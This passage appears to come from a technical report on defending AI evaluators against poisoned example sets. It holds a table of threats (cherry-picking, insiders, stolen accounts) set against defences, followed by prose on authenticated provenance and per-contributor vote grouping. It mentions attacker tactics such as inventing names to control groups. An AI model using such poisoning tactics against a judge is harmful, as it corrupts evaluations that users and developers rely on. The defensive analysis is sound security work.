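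| Cherry-picking | Balancing the verdicts avoids one cause of leniency but leaves other patterns (tested on evaluators, without an attacker) | No help if the attacker chose the whole set (argued only) | Can expose it if the record covers the pool and the draw (argued only) |
| Insiders and stolen accounts | Helps if somebody else does the vetting (argued only) | Limits one person's effect if all their examples share a group (argued only) | Entries from a permitted source pass a signature check (tested elsewhere), though the record makes removal easier (argued only) |
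| Honest unusual preferences | May reject them as mistakes (argued only) | Weakens them: CAPTURE's fixed limit cost four points of genuine preference changes (tested elsewhere) | Can preserve them for the person who supplied them (argued only) |

A developer whose evaluator serves individual users should probably start by authenticating the source of each example, so that each user's examples affect only that user's requests. For a shared judge, authentication alone is not enough, because authorised contributors can still make mistakes or turn hostile.

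Provenance can also strengthen grouped voting. Suppose five pharmacists supply three examples each. In random groups, one hostile pharmacist's examples could decide three of the five votes. If the software gives each pharmacist a separate group, the hostile one controls only one vote. The limit then applies to people instead of examples, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting more examples.

The grouping must use authenticated accounts, because an attacker who could invent three names would control three groups. Grouping also makes an honest pharmacist with unusual examples easier to outvote, because those examples are all in one group.
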